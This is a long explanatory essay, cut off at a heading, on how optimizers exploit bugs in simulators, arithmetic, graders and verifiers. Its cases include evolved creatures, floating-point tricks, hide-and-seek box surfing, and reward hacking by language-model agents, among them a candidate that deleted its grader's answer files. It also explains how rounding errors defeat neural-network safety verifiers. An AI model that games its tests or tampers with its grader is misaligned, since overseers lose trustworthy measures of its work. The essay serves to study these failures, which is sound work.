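# Optimizers that exploit flaws in the machinery that runs and scores them

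## What an optimizer is scored on, and what computes the score

An optimizer is any process that generates candidate solutions, scores them and keeps the ones that score well. Some machinery has to run each candidate and compute its score, and a flaw in that machinery can raise a score just as a good solution can. In work published in 1994, the computer-graphics researcher Karl Sims bred simulated creatures to swim fast through simulated water. Some of them twitched small body parts so quickly that errors built up in the simulator's calculation of motion and gave them free energy. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) reports that these creatures moved through the water at unrealistic speeds.

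Sims fixed the bug and then got creatures that moved in physically plausible ways. The pattern has since recurred in circuits, game-playing programs and, by 2026, AI agents that write and run their own code.

### The loop

An optimizer repeatedly proposes a candidate, runs it, scores the result and selects, so the score determines what it proposes next. Because the score doesn't show why a candidate did well, the optimizer treats one that scores well for a bad reason the same as one that scores well for a good reason.

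In *Evolved Virtual Creatures* (Sims, 1994), a computer holds a population of several hundred virtual creatures made of blocks and scores each one on a task such as swimming. The most successful survive, and the program copies, combines and randomly mutates their virtual genes, which are coded instructions for growth, to produce offspring that it tests in turn. A search that works this way is called an evolutionary algorithm. Practitioners call the score fitness and the formula behind it a fitness function. The creatures improve without planning. If a mutation happens to make a limb twitch in a way that raises the score, the creature carrying it has more offspring, later mutations refine the movement, and over enough generations the twitch spreads through the population.

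In reinforcement learning, the candidate is a policy, a rule (now usually a neural network) that turns what an agent observes into what it does next. The agent acts and receives a numerical reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the network so that actions that led to reward become more likely. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot that earns positive reward for bringing a mug closer to the sink and negative reward for breaking it. Designers reward intermediate steps as a stand-in for the finished job because a robot that starts out moving at random will almost never put a mug away, and so would learn almost nothing from a reward for that alone.

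A language model can propose the candidates. In FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system for mathematical problems, a language model writes small programs, an automatic evaluator runs and scores each one, and the model builds on the better programs in later rounds. The AI Scientist, from Sakana AI and two universities, is more open-ended. Its agent proposes an idea in machine learning, edits experiment code, runs it, plots the results and writes a paper. The model's weights need not change during such a loop, since selection can act on the programs or drafts. But reinforcement learning may well have changed the weights earlier, because developers also use it to train these models on mathematics and coding.

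Unlike Sims's creatures, language models read the task description and have absorbed a great deal of text about what people want. Dharna and colleagues discuss the hope that this would curb exploits, and reject it based on their cases. The candidates have also become harder to contain, because a program runs on the same computer as its grader and, unlike a simulated swimmer, can open files. Alex Novikov of the FunSearch team told Dharna and colleagues that asking a language model for code and then executing the code to judge it seems "particularly prone to reward hacking", because there are many ways to tamper with the environment that executes it.

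### From the task to the score

At least six layers can lie between the task a designer has in mind and the score an optimizer receives. Designers have an intended model of each layer, meaning a simplified account of what it does, and every such model leaves something out.

The written objective, at the top, is the formula or instruction that stands in for the goal. Designers assume that more of the measured quantity means more of what they want. Lehman and colleagues describe how Peter Krcah bred simulated creatures to jump and twice used a formula that went wrong. He first scored the greatest height that a creature's centre of gravity reached, and some runs produced tall towers that never moved. He then scored how far the block that started nearest the ground rose above it. Evolution produced a creature with a heavy head on a long thin pole, which kicked off, fell head first and swung its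 foot into the air, scoring nearly ten times as high as the earlier jumps. Both formulas measured height under particular starting conditions, not whether the creature jumped.

The grading program, or evaluation harness, runs the candidate, checks its output, often measures its running time, and records the score. It is ordinary software, though designers take it to be the objective written as code. It has to find certain files, and situations can arise that its author never considered. In one experiment on automatic program repair, a candidate deleted the files that held the correct answers, and the grader gave perfect scores because it had nothing left to compare against. A person or a second neural network can also do the grading, and each overlooks some things.

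Many tasks run in a simulator. The intended physics is something like Newtonian motion, but the program advances in small, discrete time steps and applies hand-written rules when two bodies touch. It is accurate for the kinds of movement its author had in mind, and Sims's swimmers moved in ways outside that range. Some newer simulators are neural networks that predict what a game will show next, and they become less accurate in situations unlike their training data.

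Simulators and graders both rely on the rarely stated assumption that computers add and multiply the way mathematics does. Processors store most numbers in a fixed number of bits, so they round, and a value too large for those bits can wrap around to zero. In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved controllers for braking aircraft on a carrier deck, and some earned perfect scores by producing a force so large that the simulator recorded it as zero.

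The arithmetic runs on a chip that is meant to follow Boolean logic, in which every signal is a 0 or a 1 and a disconnected component does nothing. The physical chip has continuous voltages, a temperature and small manufacturing differences. These never matter for most software, but when Adrian Thompson used an evolutionary algorithm to configure a chip directly, the resulting circuit relied on quirks of that one chip and on components outside the main circuit.

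The room around the hardware can also affect the score, though hardly anyone models it. In 2002, two hardware researchers, Bird and Layzell, tried to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that generates its own regular signal. Evolution instead produced a radio receiver that picked up signals from nearby computers.

A flaw low in this stack causes different errors in the layers above it. Feldt's arithmetic overflow made the simulated braking cable exert no force, so the fitness function registered low stress on the aircraft and its pilot. The formula was correct for the input it received, so inspecting it alone would have revealed nothing wrong.

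### Exploiting the objective and exploiting the machinery

The substrate is everything that runs the candidates and computes their score, from the grading program to the physical room. It does not include the written objective, so exploiting a flaw in the objective is different from exploiting a flaw in the substrate, though either can earn a good score for a bad reason.

Sims's first attempts at locomotion on land are an example of *specification gaming*, which means reaching a high score in a way that the written objective allows but its author did not want, while the substrate works as intended. Sims measured fitness as a creature's average ground velocity over a lifetime of ten simulated seconds, and hoped for limbs or snake-like motion. According to Lehman and colleagues, he got tall, rigid creatures that fell over, which converted their height into speed, and some somersaulted to keep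 that speed. The simulator was not at fault, since a tall, rigid object also falls over in the real world. Sims ended this behavior by giving each creature time to collapse before the measurement began.

The swimmers, by contrast, gained free energy that an accurate simulator would not have given them. Their speed therefore depended on the substrate departing from its intended model, and this dependence defines *substrate exploitation*.

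I(x) is the score that candidate x would get if every layer of the substrate matched its intended model, and A(x) is the score that the substrate returns. The optimizer receives only A(x). In specification gaming the two scores agree, but the designer does not want x. In substrate exploitation A(x) is high and I(x) is lower, often far lower. Designers can rarely compute I(x), but they can estimate the gap by testing for *transfer*, which means checking whether the candidate still works in a finer simulator, on another chip or in the real world. The falling creatures should pass this test and the swimmers should fail it, so passing rules out substrate exploitation but not specification gaming.

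*Reward hacking* is a broad term for getting a high score without doing what the designer meant the score to measure. Most substrate exploitation is reward hacking, but Thompson's circuit is hard to classify. It perfectly distinguished a high-frequency signal from a lower one on that chip and at that laboratory's temperature. Whether it counts as a hack depends on whether the goal was a circuit that worked in that one setup or a design that other people could copy.

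Papers use the terms reward hacking and specification gaming inconsistently. Dharna and colleagues treat the two as synonyms. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), a test of language-model agents that use tools, describes specification gaming as meeting the literal objective but not its intent, and reserves reward hacking for cases that emphasize exploiting the reward signal or the evaluation mechanism. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses reward hacking for what models learn during training and specification gaming for what a finished model does in deployment. The benchmark's wording comes closest to separating a bad formula from faulty machinery, but it puts test programs and proxy measures in the same class. Results with the same label may therefore describe quite different behaviour.

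### Where the cases come from

For a long time, researchers shared stories of these exploits by word of mouth and seldom published them, because an exploit usually meant a ruined run and a bug to fix. Two collections now document many of them.

Lehman and colleagues sent a call for anecdotes to mailing lists on digital evolution, received over 90 submissions and chose 32, which represent the work of more than 50 researchers. They posted the collection in 2018 and published a journal version in 2020. Contributors whose stories were selected became co-authors, so most of the accounts have a co-author who ran the experiment. In the journal version, they acknowledge that surprise, the criterion for inclusion, depends on the experimenter's subjective experience, but add that experimenters are well placed to report it.

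The sequel, *AI Finds A Way*, appeared in August 2026 and extends the exercise to machine learning as a whole. Lehman and Clune are among its authors. It has 26 anecdotes from the work of over 100 researchers, and it lists 16 of them as newly documented. The other ten come from interviews, papers and posts. The label "newly documented" is slightly generous, because the 16 include FunSearch and the AI Scientist, whose developers had already published some of the details. Those two were included because team members supplied more.

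Both collections include stories that aren't exploits. The first includes an evolved table that somebody built and that stayed in use for nearly two decades, and the second opens with the Go program AlphaGo beating Lee Sedol. Only some of the remaining stories involve the substrate, and the evidence for them varies in strength. The hardware cases rest on published experiments in which researchers disabled parts of a circuit or examined its output with an oscilloscope. Other cases rest mainly on what a researcher told the compilers. In one of these, two learning agents seemed to collude against a third, but the team never worked out the full mechanism. Sims's creatures have some support from the time, since his page for the 1994 video mentions outtakes that show "unexpected methods of cheating".

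A single well-described case is enough to establish that an optimizer can find a certain kind of flaw, but not how often that happens. Estimating a rate also requires counting the runs in which nothing odd occurred, and people don't report those. *AI Finds A Way* drew on a call for anecdotes about AI behaviour that surprised its creators, "especially if it could be seen as unsafe", and the compilers also approached people whose stories they had already heard. These methods favour surprising cases, while the absence of exploits that nobody noticed biases the record the other way. Lehman and colleagues conclude from the number and diversity of their stories that surprise is common in digital evolution. The diversity makes a peculiarity of one laboratory or one algorithm an unlikely explanation, but 90 stories out of an unknown number of experiments are compatible with almost any rate.

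The measured rate of reward hacking in recent language-model agents depends heavily on the task and also varies by model. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found reward hacking in 0.7% of runs on its general task suite and in over 30% on a suite of research-engineering tasks, according to *Every Model Cheats* (2026), a paper on cheating in hacking exercises. The same paper reports that, among the 13 models in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, the newest Claude models exploited the tasks 0% of the time and DeepSeek-R1-Zero 13.9%.

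## Rounding, underflow and overflow in computer arithmetic

Computer arithmetic differs from ordinary arithmetic in well-documented ways. For most numbers the differences are tiny, and they cause no problems in most programs. They become large at both ends of the range that a computer can represent, and they can decide the outcome when a program compares two nearly equal values. Search algorithms have exploited all of these weaknesses, sometimes by accident and sometimes because researchers directed them to.

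### Floating-point numbers and the gap around zero

Computers store most non-whole numbers in floating point, a binary form of scientific notation. In the common 32-bit format, float32, one bit gives the sign, eight bits give an exponent and 23 bits give a fraction. An ordinary number has the value

(−1)^s × (1 + f/2²³) × 2^(e−127)

where s is the sign bit, f is the fraction field read as a whole number, and e is the exponent field, which runs from 1 to 254. The format reserves the exponent fields 0 and 255 for special values such as zero and infinity.

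Between 1 and 2, neighbouring numbers are 2⁻²³ (about 0.00000012) apart. The spacing halves each time the exponent falls by one, so rounding changes any ordinary number by at most about six parts in a hundred million.

That pattern does not hold near zero. The smallest ordinary positive number, *min*, is 2⁻¹²⁶, or about 10⁻³⁸. The next number up is larger by 2⁻¹²⁶ × 2⁻²³ = 2⁻¹⁴⁹, but the next one down is zero, which is 2⁻¹²⁶ away. The gap below *min* is therefore 2⁻¹²⁶ / 2⁻¹⁴⁹ = 2²³, or about 8.4 million, times as wide as the gap above it. OpenAI's *Nonlinear computation in deep linear networks* (2017), a post by Jakob Foerster, gives the factor as 2²⁰, or about one million, which is inconsistent with the 23 fraction bits it counts.

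The format fills this gap with denormal numbers, which are evenly spaced values between zero and *min*. An exponent field of 0 marks them, and the fraction bits give their value. They can be slow to process, so some software turns them off and replaces any result smaller than *min* with zero. Programmers call this flushing to zero, and the loss of a small result underflow. In 2017, according to OpenAI, the matrix-multiplication library for its graphics processors kept denormals, while TensorFlow, the machine-learning framework running on top of it, flushed them in its own operations.

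Flushing can break the distributive law. In OpenAI's example, a = 0.4 × *min*, b = 0.5 × *min* and c = 1/*min*. The sum a + b is 0.9 × *min*, which is flushed to 0, so (a + b) × c = 0. Multiplying first gives numbers large enough to avoid flushing, so a × c + b × c = 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9. The two answers differ only if the addition flushes its result and the multiplication accepts denormal inputs. Both would be 0 if every operation also flushed its inputs, and 0.9 if every operation kept denormals. The mixture of library and framework that OpenAI describes can treat the two steps differently.

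In a second example from the post, which starts only from ordinary numbers, the order of addition changes the answer by a factor of 2.5. With a = 2.5 × *min*, b = −1.6 × *min* and c = *min*, the exact total is 1.9 × *min*. Adding a and b first gives 0.9 × *min*, which becomes zero, so the total is *min*. Adding b and c first gives −0.6 × *min*, which becomes zero, so the total is 2.5 × *min*.

### A linear network that computes a nonlinear function

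OpenAI set out to put this defect to work. A linear layer in a neural network multiplies its inputs x by a table of weights W and adds a set of constants b. If one such layer feeds another, the result is

W₂(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ = (W₂W₁)x + (W₂b₁ + b₂)

which is again a single linear layer with different weights and constants. Stacking linear layers therefore adds nothing to what a network can compute. Designers normally insert a nonlinear function after each layer, for instance one that replaces negative values with zero, and this makes depth useful.

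The OpenAI network had no such function. It took the 784 pixels of a small image of a handwritten digit, passed them through two layers of 512 units each, and produced ten scores, one per digit. The code divided the output of the first layer by 2¹²⁵, scaled down the constants added later by the same factor, and multiplied the final scores by 2¹²⁵. In exact arithmetic these steps cancel and the network remains linear.

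They do not cancel on the machine. Dividing by 2¹²⁵ turns 1 into 2⁻¹²⁵, which is just twice *min*. Any first-layer value between −½ and ½ therefore ends up smaller in size than *min*, and TensorFlow flushes it to zero. This gives each unit a dead zone around zero, which makes it nonlinear, and later layers can combine many such units into a more complicated function.

Foerster tested the idea on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. When he trained the deep linear network with backpropagation, the usual method, it reached 94% accuracy on the training images and 92% on unseen test images. When he kept its internal values in the underflow range and trained it with evolution strategies, which needs only measured scores, it reached over 99% on the training images and 96.7% on the test images.

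Both the training method and the range of the numbers changed between those runs, and the post includes no result for evolution strategies on ordinary-sized numbers. But a better search over purely linear functions seems unlikely to explain the whole jump from 94% to over 99% on the training images, so it is reasonable for OpenAI to credit the arithmetic.

The network does recognise digits on that software, but its accuracy depends on the software's arithmetic departing from its intended model. Running the same weights with denormals switched on throughout would remove most of the dead zone and probably much of the gain. The experiment is weak evidence that networks develop such behaviour unprompted, because values inside a network usually lie dozens of orders of magnitude above *min*, and the researchers had to move them close to it before the search could use the flaw.

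### Which search methods can sense an error in the machine

Backpropagation works out how the error would change if each weight changed slightly, by multiplying together the derivatives of all the operations between that weight and the output. The software takes each derivative from a textbook rule. For division by 2¹²⁵, the rule gives 1/2¹²⁵, even if the machine has flushed the result to zero. Backpropagation uses the values the machine computed in the forward pass, but it adjusts the weights as if the operations were exact. Foerster's post describes differentiation libraries as unable to detect nonlinearities at this scale.

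Evolution strategies use no derivative rules. The algorithm makes many copies of the network, adds small random changes to the weights of each, runs them all and records their scores. It then moves the weights towards the changes that scored well. If θ stands for all the weights, εᵢ for the i-th random change, σ for its size and F for the measured score, the estimated direction of improvement over n copies is

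(1/nσ) × Σ F(θ + σεᵢ) εᵢ

The machine itself supplies F. If flushing a number to zero helps a copy classify more digits, its score rises and the weights move toward that copy's, even though nothing in the algorithm refers to floating point. In the earlier notation, evolution strategies optimize A(x), the score the substrate returns, while backpropagation computes its gradients from the intended model behind I(x).

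Evolutionary algorithms, random trial and error, and a language model that revises a program after seeing its score all have the same sensitivity. Reinforcement learning falls in between. Its training algorithm usually differentiates the policy network, so like backpropagation it misses the effects of rounding inside that network. But it receives the reward as an outside number and needs no derivative of the simulator or the grader, so a bug in either can affect what the policy learns.

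Some simulators supply derivatives so that designers can train through them. These derivatives follow the formulas in the code, including mistaken ones, but leave out rounding. An optimizer can therefore respond to a flaw only if its method measures the layer containing the flaw, rather than assuming an ideal version of that layer.

A measured score is necessary for this kind of search to exploit a flaw, but it is not sufficient. The random changes must also produce candidates that the flaw affects, and the effect must be large enough to distinguish from noise in the scores. If a flaw helps only at one exact combination of values, the search has no gradual improvement to follow. The dead zone in OpenAI's network, by contrast, affected many units and many images at once.

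### The landing force that read as zero

Feldt discovered an overflow in his simulator by accident while evolving controllers to brake aircraft. Lehman and colleagues report that he expected the task to take many generations but got nearly perfect controllers almost at once, even for heavy bombers. The controllers also braked in very different ways, which was odd for a hard problem. Feldt found no bug in the evolutionary algorithm, so he suspected the simulator. Its calculation of the force when the aircraft's hook catches the cable had overflowed, so a huge force registered as zero and earned a perfect score.

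The anecdote's title calls this a floating-point overflow, but its text describes numbers that "roll-over" to zero, which is how integers behave. 32-bit integer arithmetic keeps only the lowest 32 bits of a result. 65,536 × 65,536 equals 2³², whose lowest 32 bits are all zero, so the computer stores 0. Standard floating point turns a result beyond its largest value, about 3.4 × 10³⁸ in float32, into infinity. An infinite force would have broken every limit in the simulation instead of satisfying them. But dividing a finite number by infinity gives zero, so the description does not rule out a floating-point overflow.

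The original publication, Feldt (1998), *Generating diverse software versions with genetic programming*, never mentions an overflow. It describes a system for stopping aircraft on a runway, while the later account places the system on a carrier deck. Feldt had converted an existing simulator from C to Java, and it advanced in steps of 62.5 milliseconds. The evolved controllers could use floating-point numbers and set a new brake pressure every ten metres of cable. The paper does not give the number format of the simulator's force calculation, so it does not settle whether an overflow occurred.

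The published scoring rules also complicate the story. A controller received penalties for exceeding limits on cable force, hook force and the pilot's deceleration, and a large penalty if the aircraft had not stopped within 335 metres. A perfect score was zero. With no force slowing it, an aircraft would have run past that point. So either the false zero entered the stress figures without affecting the simulated motion, or the early runs used different scoring rules.

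The published runs show no sign of the exploit. Feldt evolved 80 controllers in five days, each from a population of 1,000 programs over 200 generations, and tested them on 10,000 combinations of aircraft mass and speed. The best controller failed 392 of these tests and the worst failed 3,609. His doctoral thesis, *Biomimetic Software Engineering Techniques for Dependability* (Feldt, 2002), concludes that the task was too hard for the evolutionary algorithm. These results do not fit an exploit that yields nearly perfect controllers almost at once, so he had probably repaired the simulator before these runs.

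Such a flaw can be hard to spot from scores alone. In a later paper, *Genetic Programming as an Explorative Tool in Early Software Development Phases*, Feldt (1999) analysed 400 evolved controllers and found that none ever broke the limit on cable force. He suggested that the cable might be stronger than necessary and that a cheaper one would do. His reading is sensible, but the same pattern would appear if the simulator calculated forces that were too low.

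The overflow story therefore rests on Feldt's account, given about two decades later in the 2018 collection he co-authored. He is the best available witness that it happened, but the exact arithmetic remains uncertain. His 1998 paper does include a fitting warning that "it is crucial that the evaluation environment is free from errors", since every evolved program depends on it.

### Rounding errors that defeat a proof of safety

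Overflow and underflow occur at the extremes of the number range. Ordinary rounding errors are much smaller, but they can reverse a verdict decided by a very narrow margin, and an attacker can search for such cases.

Image classifiers compute a score for each class and choose the class with the highest. Pixel changes too small for a person to notice sometimes change the choice, and researchers call the altered image an adversarial example. Neural-network verifiers are programs intended to prove that no such example exists within a given distance of an original image. The network is safe around an image if L(x), the correct class's score minus the highest other score, stays above zero for every permitted alteration.

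Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, attacked MIPVerify, a verifier that expresses the network as a set of constraints and uses a commercial solver to find the smallest L. In principle, it always produces either a proof or a counterexample. But the solver computes in 64-bit floating point while the networks run in 32-bit, and different software adds the same terms in different orders. The smallest L can therefore be just above zero in the solver but just below zero when the network runs.

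Their attack first dims a certified photograph, repeatedly querying the verifier, MIPVerify, until a further change in brightness of less than one part in ten million would lose the certificate. It then uses the verifier to find the permitted alteration with the smallest L. The altered image is safe according to MIPVerify but very nearly misclassified. Finally, the attack adds random changes of at most 0.0000002 to patches of this image, runs the actual network after each one, and keeps the changes that lower L. This last stage is hill climbing on a measured score, so rounding errors in whatever software runs the network affect which changes it keeps.

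Jia and Rinard tested 32 images of handwritten digits and 32 small colour photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection, each with five implementations of the network, for a total of 320 cases. They found an adversarial image in 82 cases, 16 with digits and 66 with photographs. All five implementations failed on some images. The worst failed in 32 of its 64 cases. It used the Winograd algorithm, a shortcut that speeds up image processing but produces larger rounding errors. In 18 cases the image from the verifier already fooled the network, so they didn't need to search further.

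The attack dimmed each picture until it was at the edge, so these figures don't give the chance that a typical certified image is unsafe. The attack could also succeed more often than they suggest, because some attempts failed only when the verifier ran out of time before the search got close enough to zero.

Some verifiers get some protection from using rougher, more cautious estimates. One, CROWN, certified 29 of the 32 original digit images but none of the dimmed ones. Jia and Rinard defeated it by designing the network as well as the input. They built a two-class network in which one class always scores 0.0000001 and the other's score depends on a final unit that sits exactly at its threshold and should never switch on. CROWN proved that the unit stayed off, but rounding in the running network could switch it on, and all five implementations then gave the wrong class. This attack matters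 to anyone who uses a verifier to decide whether to accept a network from a stranger.

According to Jia and Rinard, adding a safety margin, such as verifying for changes of up to 0.1 and promising safety only up to 0.09999, does not solve the problem. Nothing limits how far rounding can move the true boundary, especially if an attacker can rescale the network's scores. By 2020, some verifiers already tracked upper and lower bounds on rounding error. Their guarantees hold only for the implementation they analyse, so switching to the Winograd shortcut or a lower-precision chip can void the proof even if the weights stay the same.

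### Mathematical records and inexact checkers

A similar weakness affects searches for mathematical objects, where a program scores a proposed object by checking whether it obeys the rules. AlphaEvolve, the successor to FunSearch, has language models rewrite whole files of code in the same kind of loop. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tested it on 67 problems. It matched the best known answers on most and improved on several. They also report a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system exploited loopholes in the set-up instead of finding genuine solutions.

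They trace some of these loopholes to checkers that tested a condition such as positivity only at separate points, although the mathematics requires it everywhere. Suppose a checker tests whether a function is positive at 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1. The function cos(200πx) passes because it equals 1 at all of those points, but it equals −1 halfway between them. A finer grid rejects this function but accepts another that oscillates faster, so adding points does not close the loophole by itself.

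In one of the 67 problems, the goal is to find a function f that is never negative and whose overlap with a shifted mirror image of itself has the lowest possible peak, relative to the square of the total area under f. A simple formula gives a peak of π/2, or about 1.5708. The best earlier result was 1.50992, only about 0.06 lower, so a small error could produce a false record. This could happen if the checker missed negative values of f between its test points or underestimated the peak.

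In this problem, restricting f to flat steps of equal width removes that danger. The overlap is then made of straight segments that meet at known, evenly spaced shifts. Its maximum must occur at one of those shifts, so checking them all covers every possible shift, and only ordinary rounding error remains.

Because of how AlphaEvolve searches, a false record has an unusually large effect on later results. In the mode that Georgiev and colleagues used to find good constructions, the language model writes a search program, which has a fixed time, for example 100 seconds, to improve on the best object found so far. One call to the model can therefore lead to millions of candidates, any of which might exploit a gap in the checker. Once an invalid object has the best score, later programs start from it and have to beat that score, so valid candidates with lower scores get no credit.

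A score that helps a search can also make it harder to enforce an exact requirement. For a problem about cylinders that must all touch one another, Georgiev and colleagues could have counted the touching pairs, but they got faster and better results from a continuous score based on the distances between cylinders, which improves as the cylinders get closer to touching. A computed gap of a trillionth of a unit does not establish that two cylinders touch, and a checker that accepts it as contact has relaxed the problem's requirement, so the final arrangement needs a stricter test than the score used in the search.

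Some of the 67 problems involve only whole numbers, so they avoid rounding. One of these concerns sets that contain a line in every direction. A second AI system derived formulas for the sizes of AlphaEvolve's constructions, and the team compared the formulas with sizes computed for several primes. In one instance, a third system turned the argument into a proof that a computer could check.

Other searches rely on the checker alone to reject invalid solutions. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) describes problems in which deterministic programs check each submitted solution. A deterministic checker always gives the same submission the same verdict, so if it tests too few points to detect that an object is invalid, it will accept that object every time.

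## Flaws in simulated worlds

Physics simulators would make errors even with exact arithmetic, because they use discrete time steps and hand-written contact rules. An optimizer that controls a simulated body will keep any movement that exploits these errors to raise its score.

### Time steps that create energy

Most simulators advance time in steps of length Δt. The simplest way to do this, Euler's method, treats a body's velocity v and acceleration a as constant during each step. It computes the next position and velocity as

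new x = x + vΔt

new v = v + aΔt

A weight on a frictionless spring shows what goes wrong. If the weight has mass m and the spring has stiffness k, the acceleration is −ω²x, where ω = √(k/m) is larger the faster the weight oscillates. The energy per unit of mass, E = ½(v² + ω²x²), should stay constant. After one Euler step it is

½[(v − ω²xΔt)² + ω²(x + vΔt)²]

When this is multiplied out, the terms containing xv cancel, leaving

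new E = (1 + (ωΔt)²) × E

Every step therefore adds energy, wherever the weight is in its swing. On a plot of v against ωx, the true motion follows a circle whose radius grows with the energy. An Euler step moves along the tangent to that circle, so it always ends outside the circle, where the energy is higher.

If ωΔt is 0.1, the energy grows by a factor of 1.01¹⁰, or about 1.1, after ten steps and about 1.8 after 60. If ωΔt is 0.5, it grows by a factor of 1.25¹⁰, or about 9.3, after ten steps and about 650,000 after 60. Oscillating five times as fast turns an error that a designer might overlook into a large source of energy.

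Sims's swimmers twitched small body parts, which in effect raised the frequency ω. Lehman and colleagues report that his simulator at first used Euler's method, which worked well for typical motion but accumulated errors when bodies moved faster. Small parts have a higher ω because their mass m is lower. With the same stiffness, a part with 1/25 of the mass oscillates five times as fast.

Water resistance should have drained some of this energy, but Euler's method can also miscalculate drag. Suppose drag slows a part in proportion to its speed, with coefficient c. Each step then multiplies the part's velocity by 1 − cΔt/m. If the part is so light that cΔt/m exceeds 2, this factor is less than −1, and the part reverses direction at every step and moves faster each time. Both errors favour small, rapidly twitching parts, and it is uncertain which one propelled the swimmers.

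Shortening the time step helps only to a limited extent. While ωΔt is small, the spring's energy grows over a simulated time T by a factor of about exp(ω²ΔtT). Halving Δt halves the exponent, but a creature that twitches twice as fast quadruples it. Updating the velocity first and then using the new velocity to update the position works better, because it keeps the spring's energy within bounds for any ωΔt below 2.

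Sims warned in his 1994 paper that evolving creatures would inevitably find round-off errors and any bug that leaked energy.

### Collisions that give bodies a push

Contact between bodies is a second source of free energy. An engine that checks for contact only at the end of each step can let a body moving at speed v sink as far as vΔt into the ground before the engine responds. Engines commonly then apply a spring-like force that grows with the depth d. Pushing the body back out gives it ½kd² of energy, where k is now the stiffness of this artificial spring. A body that had pushed its way in against the same force would already have lost that much energy, but one that moved in between two checks has lost none, so it can leave with up to ½k(vΔt)² more than it had on arrival. Doubling the time step quadruples this maximum gain.

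*Unshackling Evolution* (Cheney, MacCurdy and colleagues, 2013) evolved simulated soft robots made of cells of several materials, and the robots exploited a flaw of this kind in their simulator. To save computing time, the simulator chose each robot's time step from an estimate of its stability. It treated robots with more cells as less stable and gave them shorter steps. Lehman and colleagues describe how the robots evolved to have only a few cells, which gave them a long time step. This let their bottom cells sink into the ground undetected. The physics engine then pushed the cells out, which made the robots vibrate and drift quickly across the floor.

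The robot's body plan determined how accurately it was simulated, so evolution could select for bodies that were simulated less accurately. The team raised the minimum size of a robot, increased damping at contact with the ground and adjusted the time-step rule. Damping absorbs the spurious energy, while the other two changes make robots less likely to sink deep into the ground.

Sims's jumping creatures knocked the corners of two of their own body parts together in a certain way, which triggered an error in the collision code and threw them into the air "like super-strong grasshoppers". Other creatures grew paddle-like appendages and moved by hitting themselves with them. Neither trick would work in reality, because the forces between two parts of the same body are equal and opposite, so they cannot move its centre of mass. Sims patched these bugs too, and the creatures then evolved other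 unexpected ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics.

During development of the video game NERO, players could build walls to teach evolving robots to navigate around obstacles. The robots instead evolved a wiggle that carried them up and over the walls. According to Lehman and colleagues, this exploited a little-known bug in the Torque game engine, and the developers had to close the loophole before the robots would walk around the walls.

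A model can also leave out the repulsion between bodies. The computer scientist William Punch worked with physicists to search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, using an evolutionary algorithm and the physicists' well-tested model of the forces between atoms. The algorithm placed all the atoms at the same point. The physicists patched the model to forbid this, but the next results, which had very low energy, broke a different physical law, and they ended the collaboration.

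#### Hide-and-seek

The best-known contact exploits come from a game of hide-and-seek at OpenAI. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) used reinforcement learning to train teams of one to three hiders and one to three seekers in MuJoCo, a physics engine. The arena held walls, two ramps and three to nine boxes, and the agents could grab, move and lock the ramps and boxes in place. Seekers could not move during the first 40% of each game. After that, at each time step, hiders received a reward of 1 if all of them were hidden and −1 if a seeker saw any of them, and seekers received the opposite.

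After about 25 million games, the hiders were building shelters from boxes. About 75 million games later, the seekers were using ramps to jump in, and after another 10 million the hiders had learned to lock the ramps at the edge of the arena first. The researchers expected progress to end there, but by 380 million games the seekers had learned to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb from the ramp onto the box, ride it to the shelter and jump inside. Baker and colleagues call this box surfing.

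In this environment, an agent's move action applied a force to its own body whether or not it was touching the ground. An agent standing on a box could therefore move both itself and the box by gripping the box and using the move action. A real person cannot drag a box they are standing on by pulling at it, because the person and the box exert equal and opposite forces on each other.

The researchers left box surfing in and counted it as the fifth of six stages of learning. In the sixth, the hiders responded by locking every box before building a shelter. This only partly worked, and the hiders' reward kept falling, probably because teams of one or two often ran out of time to lock all the boxes.

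Dharna and colleagues report that the hiders pushed a ramp into a corner of the arena at just the right angle to send it through the wall, where the seekers could not use it. The physics engine may have separated overlapping bodies by the shortest route, which would push an object out on the far side of a wall once it had sunk more than halfway through. Seekers could also launch themselves upward by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle, according to the technology site Packt Hub.

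Before the arena had a boundary, hiders could also carry a box as a shield and run away indefinitely. Dharna and colleagues say this strategy always won, but according to Packt Hub's list of the exploits, it rarely arose. The arena's designers added walls and a penalty of 10 for any agent that went too far outside an 18-metre square. In a simpler version of the arena, agents also lost reward for taking an object outside. Such a rule penalizes pushing a ramp through a wall but doesn't fix the faulty contact physics.

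### Bugs in games and the programs around them

A video game is supposed to follow a set of rules, but a bug can let a player score in ways those rules were not meant to allow. An evolutionary algorithm exploited a bug in the Atari game Q*bert that had apparently gone unnoticed for decades.

Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, trained networks of about 1.7 million weights to play eight Atari games from screen images. In each round, their algorithm made 798 randomly altered copies of the current network, played one game with each and combined the alterations from the 50 highest-scoring copies. A training run took ten hours on 400 processors.

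About two hours in, the three Q*bert runs had average scores of 8,000, 6,625 and 5,850. At the end, the best run averaged 263,242, while the other two averaged 16,673 and 5,137. Lehman and colleagues put the previous record at around 24,000.

In the best run, the network completed the first level and then hopped between platforms, seemingly at random. The game did not advance to the second level. The platforms blinked and the score rose rapidly until the time limit of 100,000 frames, reaching a total close to a million. The game's counter only goes up to 99,999, so it rolled over repeatedly. Neither the researchers nor the original developers, who had worked on a different version of the game, could explain the bug.

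The exploit was unreliable, and the same network scored low in 22 of 30 test games. Eight games at about 960,000 points and 22 at about 10,000 would produce almost exactly the reported average. The games differed only in a random number of idle actions at the start, up to 30, so the bug seems to depend on precise timing.

Another Q*bert strategy may or may not exploit a flaw in the game program, because two accounts of it conflict. The player lures an enemy into jumping off the pyramid with it, collects points for the kill, and repeats. Chrabaszcz and colleagues say the player loses a life each time but earns enough points to gain a new one, which would be a legitimate, if odd, use of the rules. Lehman and colleagues, who include Chrabaszcz and Hutter, say the game fails to count the lost life, which they call a known bug.

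#### A legal move that crashed its opponents

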